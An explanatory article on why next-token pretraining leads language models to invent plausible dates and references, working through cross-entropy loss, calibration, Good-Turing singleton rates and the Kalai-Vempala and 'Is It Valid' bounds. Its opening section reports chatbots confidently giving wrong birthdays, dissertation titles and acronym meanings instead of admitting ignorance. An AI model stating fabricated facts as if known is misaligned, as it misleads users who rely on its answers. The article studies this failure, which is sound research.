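# Why next-token pretraining makes language models invent plausible dates and citations

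## What a language model learns and how it writes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain false dates, names or references that look ordinary. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

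Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a simple example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025 they used the DeepSeek app to ask DeepSeek-V3, then among the strongest freely downloadable models, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt told the model to respond with a day and month if it knew the date. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", that is, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday falls in autumn. Each was a real calendar date in the requested format, but the model was supposed to give a date only if it knew the answer.

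Three attempts to answer a question about one person illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how common it is. Longer answers also go wrong in the same way. When the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek's R1 model named a thesis on algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout named one on algorithms for playing games, from MIT in 2007. The dissertation dates from 2001. None of the models searched the web, and none gave the right title or year.

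Newer models did no better. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund listed in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked for more context.

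### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages usually break into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Unusual strings also break up, so the name DEEPSEEK in capitals can become the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Software replaces each token with an index number and then with a list of numbers that the neural network can process.

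The network takes the text so far, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin use the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Words that would make no sense there, such as "wasn't", get probabilities close to zero. A further step has to turn these probabilities into text.

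The software picks one token, typically at random according to the probabilities, so "all" follows "So long and thanks for" about 44 times in a hundred. It appends the chosen token to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for all" are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", and small amounts for "our" and "of". The software repeats these steps until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. From the second step on, the context includes the model's own earlier output, which the network processes in the same way as the words the user typed.

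A language model answers questions by predicting the next token, as it does with any other text. If the context contains the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by a cue for an answer, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes very likely. Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to the training text, which contains many lists of questions followed by answers. A chatbot generates text the same way, but it puts a hidden set of instructions, the system prompt, before the user's message.

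Random picking explains why the three dates in the birthday test differed. If the model had put nearly all its probability on one date, it would almost certainly have given that date all three times. The different answers suggest that it spread its probability over many dates, but they do not explain why it put the probability on dates rather than on an admission of ignorance.

### Pretraining, the base model and post-training

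The probabilities come from training, and developers train a chatbot's model in two broad phases. In the first, called pretraining, the training software takes a very large body of text and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The software compares each prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability the model gives that token in that context. These adjustments reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a parlour game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each miss.

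A model learns many things by predicting the next word. To predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is", it needs some arithmetic. To complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is", it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf. It also learns grammar and spelling this way, since misspelled words are rare in well-edited text. As Jurafsky and Martin warn, words like "learn" and "know" are shorthand here, and they don't imply that anything in the network resembles human understanding.

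According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model in the birthday test has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this text consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained and has had no other training. It continues text, which is not always what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a 6-year-old. When told to translate "The small dog" into French, a model wrote the English sentence "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are reasonable continuations of a page of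 text, but they do not answer the user.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example instructions paired with good responses, still by predicting tokens. They then usually show it pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and train it towards the preferred kind. In a further round, they reward correct results on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 1.5 million example responses, then with rewards.

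Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million hours of processor time, while post-training took 5,000, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Computing time is a crude measure of influence, and a small amount of post-training clearly changes how a model responds. But given such a large difference, pretraining is probably where the model learned most of the dates and names it can reproduce.

Chatbot users almost always interact with the post-trained model rather than the base model. DeepSeek, for example, calls its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and its post-trained model DeepSeek-V3. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that the public also uses the model through a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the response begins. The three false birthdays therefore came from a system that had been through both pretraining and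 post-training. Such an error may start in pretraining and survive post-training, or post-training may make it worse, and the birthday test alone cannot show which happened. Kalai and colleagues accordingly analyse the two phases separately.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A wrong birthday in the right format fits this definition because a reader could easily believe it, whereas a greeting full of spelling mistakes is an error that nobody would take for a fact.

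Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) draw the boundary differently in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination. They distinguish two kinds, one of which, intrinsic hallucination, contradicts the text that the user supplied. Suppose a user pastes in a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where the document says they were held. The answer "Paris" is true of the world but is still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. Kalai and colleagues also count DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as intrinsic. In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3, although the question itself shows that the word has only one D.

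An extrinsic hallucination is an error about the world, made with no supplied text to check against. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. Invented birthdays, dissertation titles and journal references are also extrinsic hallucinations.

For this second kind, Bang and colleagues judge the output against the training text rather than the world. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that was false, but they do not call it a hallucination because the model had reproduced its training text faithfully. The distinction is useful to developers, since stale knowledge and invention call for different remedies. It is harder for everyone else to apply, because companies seldom let outsiders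 inspect the training text. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to bring the various definitions together. They define a hallucination as a visible mismatch between a model's output and some reference world, and say that whoever runs a test should state which world that is. For a birthday or a reference the choice is easy, because the date can be checked in a civil register and the article in a journal, so the plain definition, a plausible false statement, is enough.

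A model that lacks the right answer can avoid giving a false one by abstaining, for example by responding "I don't know" or asking for more context. OpenAI sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and ranks errors as worse than abstentions. A model that abstained from every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. In the birthday test, however, abstaining was plainly the best response for a model that didn't know the date.

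Calibration differs from accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the analogy of a weather forecaster, inspired by Dawid's 1982 work. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, about 20 per cent of the days given a 20 per cent chance, and so on for other probabilities.

A forecaster can be calibrated but uninformative. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten, and forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning, is calibrated. A model that had no information about a person and gave each of 365 possible birthdays the same probability would also be calibrated, since each date would be right about once in 365 cases. If the software then picked one of those dates at random and printed it, the date would be wrong 364 times out of 365, and a reader could not tell from the printed date how low its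 probability was.

Jurafsky and Martin state flatly that language models are not well calibrated, but the evidence depends on the phase of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports tests of calibration based on the meaning of answers rather than their exact wording. The tests covered models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but they became underconfident when they first reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Post-trained models, which are the ones people actually use, are less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports experiments on six models before and after training on example instructions. That training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised a standard measure of the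 gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1%, and the chat template added another 2.74%.

### Correct form, false content

Pretrained models rarely make some kinds of mistakes. OpenAI gives spelling errors and unmatched parentheses as examples. Models also rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong or invent the capital of a country. Their factual errors are concentrated in particular kinds of detail, such as Kalai's birthday and references to books and articles. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes such references as a prominent source of hallucinations.

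In such cases the form is usually correct. The false birthdays had a valid day and month in the requested order. The false dissertations each had an academic title, a believable year and a well-known university. The same token-by-token process that spells "dissertation" correctly produced all of these false details. Why does a system that almost never misspells a word or misplaces a bracket invent dates and references?

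## What next-token training rewards in a date or a reference

Pretraining aims only to lower the model's cross-entropy loss. The model can do this by learning the form of dates and references, which recurs throughout the training text, or by learning particular facts, most of which seldom recur. A rough calculation shows how much each kind of learning lowers the loss.

### How the loss scores a prediction

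For each token in the training text, the software computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. It is 0 bits for a token with probability 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand. In the textbook example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", so the loss there would be about 1.2 bits.

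The chain rule of probability extends this to whole documents. The probability of a document is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x₁x₂…xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

In the textbook example, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, which costs 1.6 bits. The separate costs of "all" (1.2) and "the" (0.4) add up to the same total. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Adam Tauman Kalai, write the loss in one line, with p̂ for the model's probabilities and E for the average over documents x from the training distribution:

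L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)] = E[−Σᵢ log p̂(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]

The bits also have a practical meaning, which Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, use to explain what models learn and in what order. Software can use a model's predictions to compress a text without losing anything, and the compressed file takes about as many bits as the model's total loss on that text. Better predictions give a shorter file, but only up to a point. Even someone who knew the exact probability of every continuation could not say which one would come next, and this remaining uncertainty, the entropy of the text, sets a floor. The loss is the sum of two parts:

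loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence of the model from the text

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each token the same probability that the token has of following the context in real text.

Suppose ten texts mention a minor composer's birthday, and seven give 4 May while three give 5 May. A model that assigns the two dates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the date, the lowest any split can achieve. A model that assigns 0.1 to 4 May and 0.9 to 5 May has an average loss of 2.37 bits, even if 5 May is the true date. The loss is calculated from the text and the model's probabilities for it, not from the composer's actual birthday.

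### How truth can affect the loss indirectly

Correct answers might still have some advantage in training, for example because they are more regular than errors. Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that reproduced the frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct ones got between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, depending on the size of the model. They fell short of half because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

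Random errors did a little worse. The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution to them 59 per cent of the time, while the smaller models showed no preference for it. In further tests with up to 3.08 billion parameters, models preferred the correct solution 55 per cent of the time when they could not predict which false answer a problem would come with, and 43 per cent when they could learn to predict it. Krestnikov suspected that models disfavour random errors because they are harder to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not.

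The models are small and the problems artificial, but the results fit the formula. They also suggest that any such preference would do little to help a model get a birthday right. Correct algebra follows from the problem, which might give it an advantage over a random error, whereas 4 May and 5 May are equally arbitrary.

Next-token training can also reward detecting falsehoods indirectly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that false statements cluster. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can predict the second better. As evidence, they use news articles in which annotators judged whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by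 chance. This is weak support, because the label probably marks events that the article itself reports as not having happened, rather than errors in the article.

Their experiment is more convincing. They trained a one-layer network on made-up pairs of facts, in which both were correct or both were random. The pairs were not labelled as correct or random, yet the network learned to represent correct and incorrect contexts differently and used this to adjust its confidence in the second fact. The gain is small, however. In an idealised version of this set-up, recognising unreliable texts lowers the average loss on the next fact by at most 1 bit, which happens only when half of all texts are unreliable. If one text in a hundred is unreliable, the average loss falls by about 0.08 bits.

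Here, too, "correct" means only that the training text usually gives this answer for this subject. A model that has not stored a person's birthday has nothing to compare a date with. On a page full of falsehoods, a model lowers its loss by predicting more falsehoods.

### A birthday in bits

We can calculate the training loss on a birthday written as a month and a day, such as "March 14", if we make a few simplifying assumptions: the month and the day are one token each, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and birthdays are spread evenly over 365 days.

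| What the model has learned | Probability it gives to the right date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every pair of tokens is equally likely | 1 in 2.5 billion | 31.2 bits |
| The form only: every real date is equally likely | 1 in 365 | 8.5 bits |
| This person's birthday | close to 1 | about 0 bits |

Learning the form removes 22.7 of the 31.2 bits of loss. The chain rule splits the remaining 8.5 into about 3.6 for the month and 4.9 for the day. Real birthdays are not quite evenly spread, so a model that had learned which dates are common would have a slightly lower loss.

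Learning the form of a date lowers a model's loss by 22.7 bits on every date in the corpus. Learning one person's birthday lowers it by 8.5 bits, and only in texts that mention that birthday. If a hypothetical corpus contains ten million birthdays and three of its texts give one particular person's, learning the form lowers the total loss by 227 million bits, and learning that person's birthday lowers it by about 26.

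Knowing all the birthdays would save a further 85 million bits, so the loss does reward facts, but the model has to learn much more to get that saving. It can save the 227 million bits by learning a short list of months and the number of days in each, whereas the 85 million come from many separate facts, each of which saves only a little and doesn't help predict the others. As Horokh and Rizzo put it, grammar has a more succinct description than birthdays.

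Pan and colleagues expect a model of limited size to learn first the patterns that lower the loss most, which are the patterns of syntax that recur in every sentence. It would then learn common facts, and rarer facts only if it had capacity left. In their experiments with invented people, small models learned only the most frequent facts and larger models gradually added less frequent ones, which fits the prediction about facts.

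The same order appears as a single model trains. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on made-up biographies, each giving a person's name and six attributes, including birth date, birthplace and university. The researchers first calculated the lowest loss a model could reach if it knew how common each value was but nothing about individuals. For the month and day in the example above, that level is 8.5 bits. Their models reached the corresponding level early in training and then plateaued. They started to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

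During the plateau, a model could produce well-formed dates but could not match them to the right people. Large commercial models train on far more text and get past this stage for famous people. For someone mentioned in few texts, a model may still be at about the 8.5-bit level when training ends.

### The best prediction without the fact

If the training text contained no errors, only one date would ever follow "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A model that matched the text perfectly would give that date all the probability and never get it wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes this point, but such a model would need unlimited error-free text. A real model trains on a finite amount, and if the birthday is missing from that text, even ideal autocomplete software trained on it may invent one.

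The loss also determines what a model should predict when it hasn't learned a person's birthday. Suppose that for every such person it put 90 per cent of its probability on one date and spread the remaining 10 per cent over the other 364. The favoured date would be right about once in 365 cases, and the average loss would be 11.8 bits. Spreading the probability evenly would give a loss of 8.5 bits. Training therefore pushes the model away from confident guesses and towards an even spread over real dates. Moving probability from dates to a statement that the date is unknown would usually raise the loss, because a sentence that has reached "was born on" seldom continues that way.

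The even spread is a calibrated prediction, and the false statement appears when the software samples a date from it. The software might pick July, with a probability of about one in twelve, and then the 3rd from July's 31 days. The resulting text doesn't show this uncertainty, because a model that had stored the birthday and gave it a probability of 0.99 would produce a date in the same form.

Always picking the most probable token would not stop a model from inventing dates. The model would output whichever date was slightly more probable than the others, and that date would still almost certainly be wrong. Repeated attempts would give the same wrong date, which could make it look more reliable.

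Real models do not quite reach this ideal. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began to learn about individuals, giving too much probability to particular values instead of spreading it evenly. The even spread over 365 dates is the best case for a model without the fact, and an actual model's probabilities may be less informative.

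### A reference, field by field

A reference follows even stricter conventions than a date and contains more separate facts. Suppose a model is writing the reference list of a review article about how honeybees navigate. It has learned the conventions of such lists and has a general knowledge of the field, but it hasn't learned any individual article. The figures below are invented for illustration. In them, each part of the reference is a single choice, except the title, which is one choice per word, and the options the model can't rule out are equally likely.

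| Part of the reference | Options left (illustrative) | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and order of fields | nearly always one | 0.1 in all |
| First author's surname | 200 | 7.6 |
| Year | 40 | 5.3 |
| Title of ten words | 16 for each word | 40 |
| Journal | 30 | 4.9 |
| Volume | 100 | 6.6 |
| First page | 1,500 | 10.6 |
| Last page | 15 | 3.9 |

The commas, brackets and full stops add almost nothing to the training loss, because reference lists repeat them thousands of times in the same places. The topic narrows the choice of surname and journal. For example, a few hundred people write regularly about honeybee navigation, and they publish mostly in a limited set of journals, so a model can learn which names and journals belong together without learning who wrote which article. Several years may be plausible. The title has to contain words that suit the subject, but they can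 be combined in a great many ways.

The volume and page numbers have the least to do with the topic. Some journals publish one volume a year, and a model that had learned a journal's numbering could work out the volume from the year. No similar rule gives the first page, but once the text contains one, the last page has to be slightly higher, and a model can learn that from any reference list.

The fields of a reference also fit together, because the model predicts each one from those already in the text. After the surname of a bee researcher, it raises the probability of titles about bees, and after such a title it raises the probability of journals that publish that kind of work. This lowers the loss on real references, whose fields are related in this way. When the model invents a reference, the same learned relationships lead it to give a nonexistent article a suitable author and journal.

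Chatbots' answers about Kalai's dissertation show this narrowing. The false titles that he and his colleagues got all contained the word "learning", which is his field, and the false years were all within six years of the correct one. The models had evidently learned his subject and roughly when he was a student, but could not reproduce the title. Post-training may have contributed, but this pattern is what we would expect from the loss.

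In the honeybee example, the fields add up to 79 bits, so any particular reference has a probability of one in 2⁷⁹. Even if 20,000 real articles on the subject existed, the chance that the software would sample one of them with every field correct would be below one in ten billion billion. The figures are invented, but the general conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, build the same imbalance into their mathematical model, since there are vastly more plausible citations than existing ones. A model will hardly ever produce a real reference unless it has learned the individual article as well as the conventions and the topic.

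### Good prediction and truthful writing

A model that can assign a probability to a text can also write one, by the chain rule of probability. Kalai and Vempala call this equivalence mathematically trivial but profound in its implications, because prediction and generation have different aims. Their example begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" and gives glowing reviews as the reason. When a phone keyboard suggests the next word, "sandwich" and "salad" are both good predictions after "tuna", and the person typing knows what Alexa ate and picks the right one. When a model writes the whole sentence, nobody supplies that knowledge. The model combines a likely name, food, restaurant, day and reason, and almost every sentence it could make this way is false.

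During pretraining, the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the words that someone actually wrote. In a sentence about Alexa's lunch, a model can do well by giving reasonable probabilities to both "sandwich" and "salad", although at most one of them is true. When the model generates text, the software has to choose one, so reasonable probabilities are no longer enough to ensure that the sentence is true.

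The loss also penalizes two kinds of mistake very differently. If a model gives almost no probability to a sentence that then appears in the text, the penalty is very large, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss has no term for a false sentence that never appears, so giving it probability increases the loss only by leaving less for real sentences, since probabilities must add up to 1. A model that has not learned a person's birthday therefore does best to keep some probability on all 365 dates, including the 364 wrong ones.

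Kalai and colleagues point out that a model never states a falsehood if it always abstains or if it only recites random documents from an error-free training set. Both kinds of model predict new text poorly. The reciting model assigns zero probability to every document it has not seen, so its loss on the first new document is infinite. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. Cross-entropy loss strongly favours covering the valid statements, even if the model then produces some invalid ones.

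Better prediction can make false statements more convincing. Kalai and Vempala point to older models that predicted each word from only the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated word by word, but invented facts were not a major problem because the output was mostly gibberish. A modern model has learned grammar, topic and the layout of a reference, so its guesses sound believable. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model would hallucinate if it were optimized for predictive accuracy. Their argument covers only facts that cannot be determined from the training text, but there would be many of those even for a very capable model.

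### A corpus without labels

As Kalai and colleagues note, the text in a pretraining corpus isn't labeled true or false. In many other kinds of machine learning, each example comes with the right answer, as when a photograph is labeled "cat" or "dog". The corpus consists of examples of fluent language, and the model has to approximate their overall distribution. Some pages do correct errors, for instance by calling a claim a myth, but the model trains on those words the same way as on any others.

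The missing labels matter because a statement's absence from the corpus is little evidence that it is false, since most true birthdays are absent too. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this problem mathematically in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their model, a detector receives a stream of true statements and must eventually decide whether everything a language model outputs is true. It is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but not told which world it is in. They prove that for most such lists, the task is impossible if the detector receives only true statements.

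Suppose, for example, that the statements are whole numbers, and that either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit are. The language model outputs every whole number. A detector that has seen true numbers up to 1,000 cannot tell whether 1,001 is false or has simply not come up yet. If 1,001 does come up, the same doubt applies to 1,002. A single number labelled "false" would show that there is a limit. Karbasi and colleagues prove that labelled examples of both kinds make detection possible for every countable list of worlds.

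The theorem concerns detectors, not the models that write the text, and it assumes that the training data contain no errors. It also does not rule out truthful writing. Karbasi and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, in a closely related setting, an algorithm shown only true statements can eventually generate new true ones. But that algorithm does not have to cover everything that might be true, whereas a model with a low cross-entropy loss has to give some probability to whatever real text may contain.

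Labels alone would not stop a model from inventing birthdays either. In the positive result of Karbasi and colleagues, the detector eventually sees every statement with its label, including those about each person's birthday. A finite corpus does not guarantee this. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to sorting pet photographs. With millions of labelled pictures, an algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, even a very good algorithm would keep making errors on new pets, because a photograph does not show the day the animal was born.

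## Why facts that appear once in the training text lead to errors

A birthday doesn't follow from any other fact about a person, so a model can give it reliably only if the training text contains it. How often a base model invents birthdays therefore depends partly on how many are missing from that text. Nobody can count the missing ones directly, but the facts that appear exactly once provide a simple estimate of their share.

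### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose a small corpus contains 20 mentions of birthdays. Einstein's appears six times, Virginia Woolf's four times, Darwin's three times and Marie Curie's twice. Five other people's birthdays appear once each. If we read one more birthday from the same source, how likely is it to belong to someone whose birthday hasn't appeared yet?

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of mentions, which here is 5 in 20, or 25 per cent. If we remove any one of the 20 mentions, the other 19 still contain that birthday if it belongs to Einstein, Woolf, Darwin or Curie, but not if it belongs to one of the five people who appear once. Five of the 20 mentions therefore give a birthday that the other 19 don't contain, and we can expect about the same share of future mentions to be new.

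The missing mass is the probability that the next mention will be new. The estimator was Alan Turing's idea, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It is rough for 20 mentions but improves as the sample grows. Kalai and Vempala use a result that puts the estimate within about 7.3/√n of the true missing mass with 99 per cent probability, where n is the number of mentions. For a million mentions, that is about 0.7 percentage points.

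The same calculation on a language model's training text gives the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which Kalai and Vempala called the monofact rate. Even a corpus that covers much of the web can contain many such facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that notes of public meetings and personal posts contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicate pages before training, which can leave a repeated fact with only one appearance. Collecting more text may not lower the rate much, because in data with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear once often stays constant as the dataset grows.

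### A lower bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at about the singleton rate or more. They assumed a simplified world in which each document states at most one fact, the training text contains no errors, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts in this world are arbitrary, so once the training text is fixed, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true. False statements also greatly outnumber true ones.

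Their definition of calibration applies to whole statements, not to tokens. Put all the statements that the model produces with the same probability into one group. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average probability of the group's statements in real text. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from this, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 99 per cent probability, whatever the learning algorithm,

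hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 6.2/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for a large corpus. The third is tiny for statements such as references, which have vastly more false versions than true ones. If the model is also calibrated, almost nothing remains to subtract from the singleton rate.

The proof has three steps:

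1. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of real text that states facts missing from the training text is about equal to the singleton rate.
2. A calibrated model gives about the same total probability to statements it has not seen. Calibration fixes only the total for each group, and a group can mix seen and unseen statements, so the two totals may differ. The difference is small on average because unseen statements are so much more numerous.
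3. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones. Almost all the probability that the model gives to unseen statements therefore goes to false ones.

The approximations in steps 2 and 3 each introduce an error that averages no more than the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations. Turning this average into a guarantee that holds with 99 per cent probability produces the factor of 300.

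No general lower bound can be much higher than this one. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise outputs a random fact from the training text. The model would be useless for writing text, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

This simple model gets every fact in the training text right, even those that appear only once, so all its errors involve facts missing from the text. The bound therefore uses singletons to estimate how much the text leaves out, and does not imply that a model must get the singletons themselves wrong. Real models do fail to recall many facts that appear once, and the bound does not include those errors.

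For birthdays, however, the bound is too weak to be useful. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the formula gives a positive number only if the singleton rate is above 82 per cent. The bound also leaves out questions and the option of abstaining. A later theorem deals with all three problems.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

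Kalai and colleagues published the later theorem as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. They compare writing with the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. A calibrated model can't write only true birthdays if nobody can tell them from false ones.

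The version without questions uses these terms:

- **V** and **E** are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. All the statements are plausible, so gibberish is left out.
- **p(x)** is the probability of statement x in the text from which the training data come, which contains no errors. **p̂(x)** is the probability that the model writes x.
- **err** is the total probability that the model gives to statements in E, which is its hallucination rate.
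- **err_iiv** is the misclassification rate on a test called "Is It Valid". Half the test statements come from p and are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model serves as the classifier: a statement counts as "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and as "error" otherwise.
- **δ** is a measure of miscalibration. If T is the set of statements above the threshold, δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between the shares of the model's output and of real text that fall in T.

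The theorem holds for every model p̂:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

To prove it, let B be the set of all statements at or below the threshold, and look at T and B separately.

The classifier accepts every statement in T, the set above the threshold, so its only mistakes there are the false ones. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. The false statements in T therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

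**Below the threshold.** The classifier rejects everything in B, so its mistakes there are the valid statements. Valid statements make up half the test, in proportion to p, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to err_iiv, and twice that is p(B). We now need to know how often the model writes a false statement from B:

- The model's total probability for B is at least p(B) − δ. T and B together contain everything, so if p̂ and p differ by δ on T, they also differ by δ on B.
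- At most |V|/|E| of this probability can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.
- The remainder, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to false statements.

Adding the results for T and B gives the theorem.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of one person's birthday shows. Suppose there are 365 possible statements about the date, and real text contains only the true one. A model that hasn't learned the date gives each statement a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. It misjudges only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is one half. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

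The theorem has to hold for models that never state a falsehood, and Horokh and Rizzo check three of them. A perfect copy of the training distribution makes no errors and classifies almost perfectly, and the term |V|/|E| accounts for any rare valid statements that it rejects. A model that always outputs "I don't know" rejects every other valid statement, so err_iiv is close to one half, but δ is close to 1 because real text seldom consists of "I don't know", and the two effects cancel. A model that picks valid statements at random classifies perfectly and has a δ of 0, but building it would require a complete list of valid statements.

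Statisticians have long studied why classifiers make mistakes, and the theorem lets us apply their explanations to language models. A classifier may make mistakes because the data follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or because it is a poor fit for the problem, however much data it has.

### Why minimising the loss makes δ small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could easily lower its loss.

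Suppose 70 per cent of real text falls in T, but the model gives T a total probability of only 50 per cent. Multiplying the model's probability for every statement in T by 2.33, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, raises the total for T to 70 per cent and lowers the average loss by about 0.12 bits per statement. This only moves probability from one large set of statements to another, so the model learns nothing new about any particular fact.

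For a general multiplier s, with T held fixed and natural logarithms, the loss is

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) × ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T))

The second term is the reduction in loss on real statements in T, whose probabilities have risen by a factor of s. The third is the loss added by rescaling. At s = 1, which is the original model, the slope of this function is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum.

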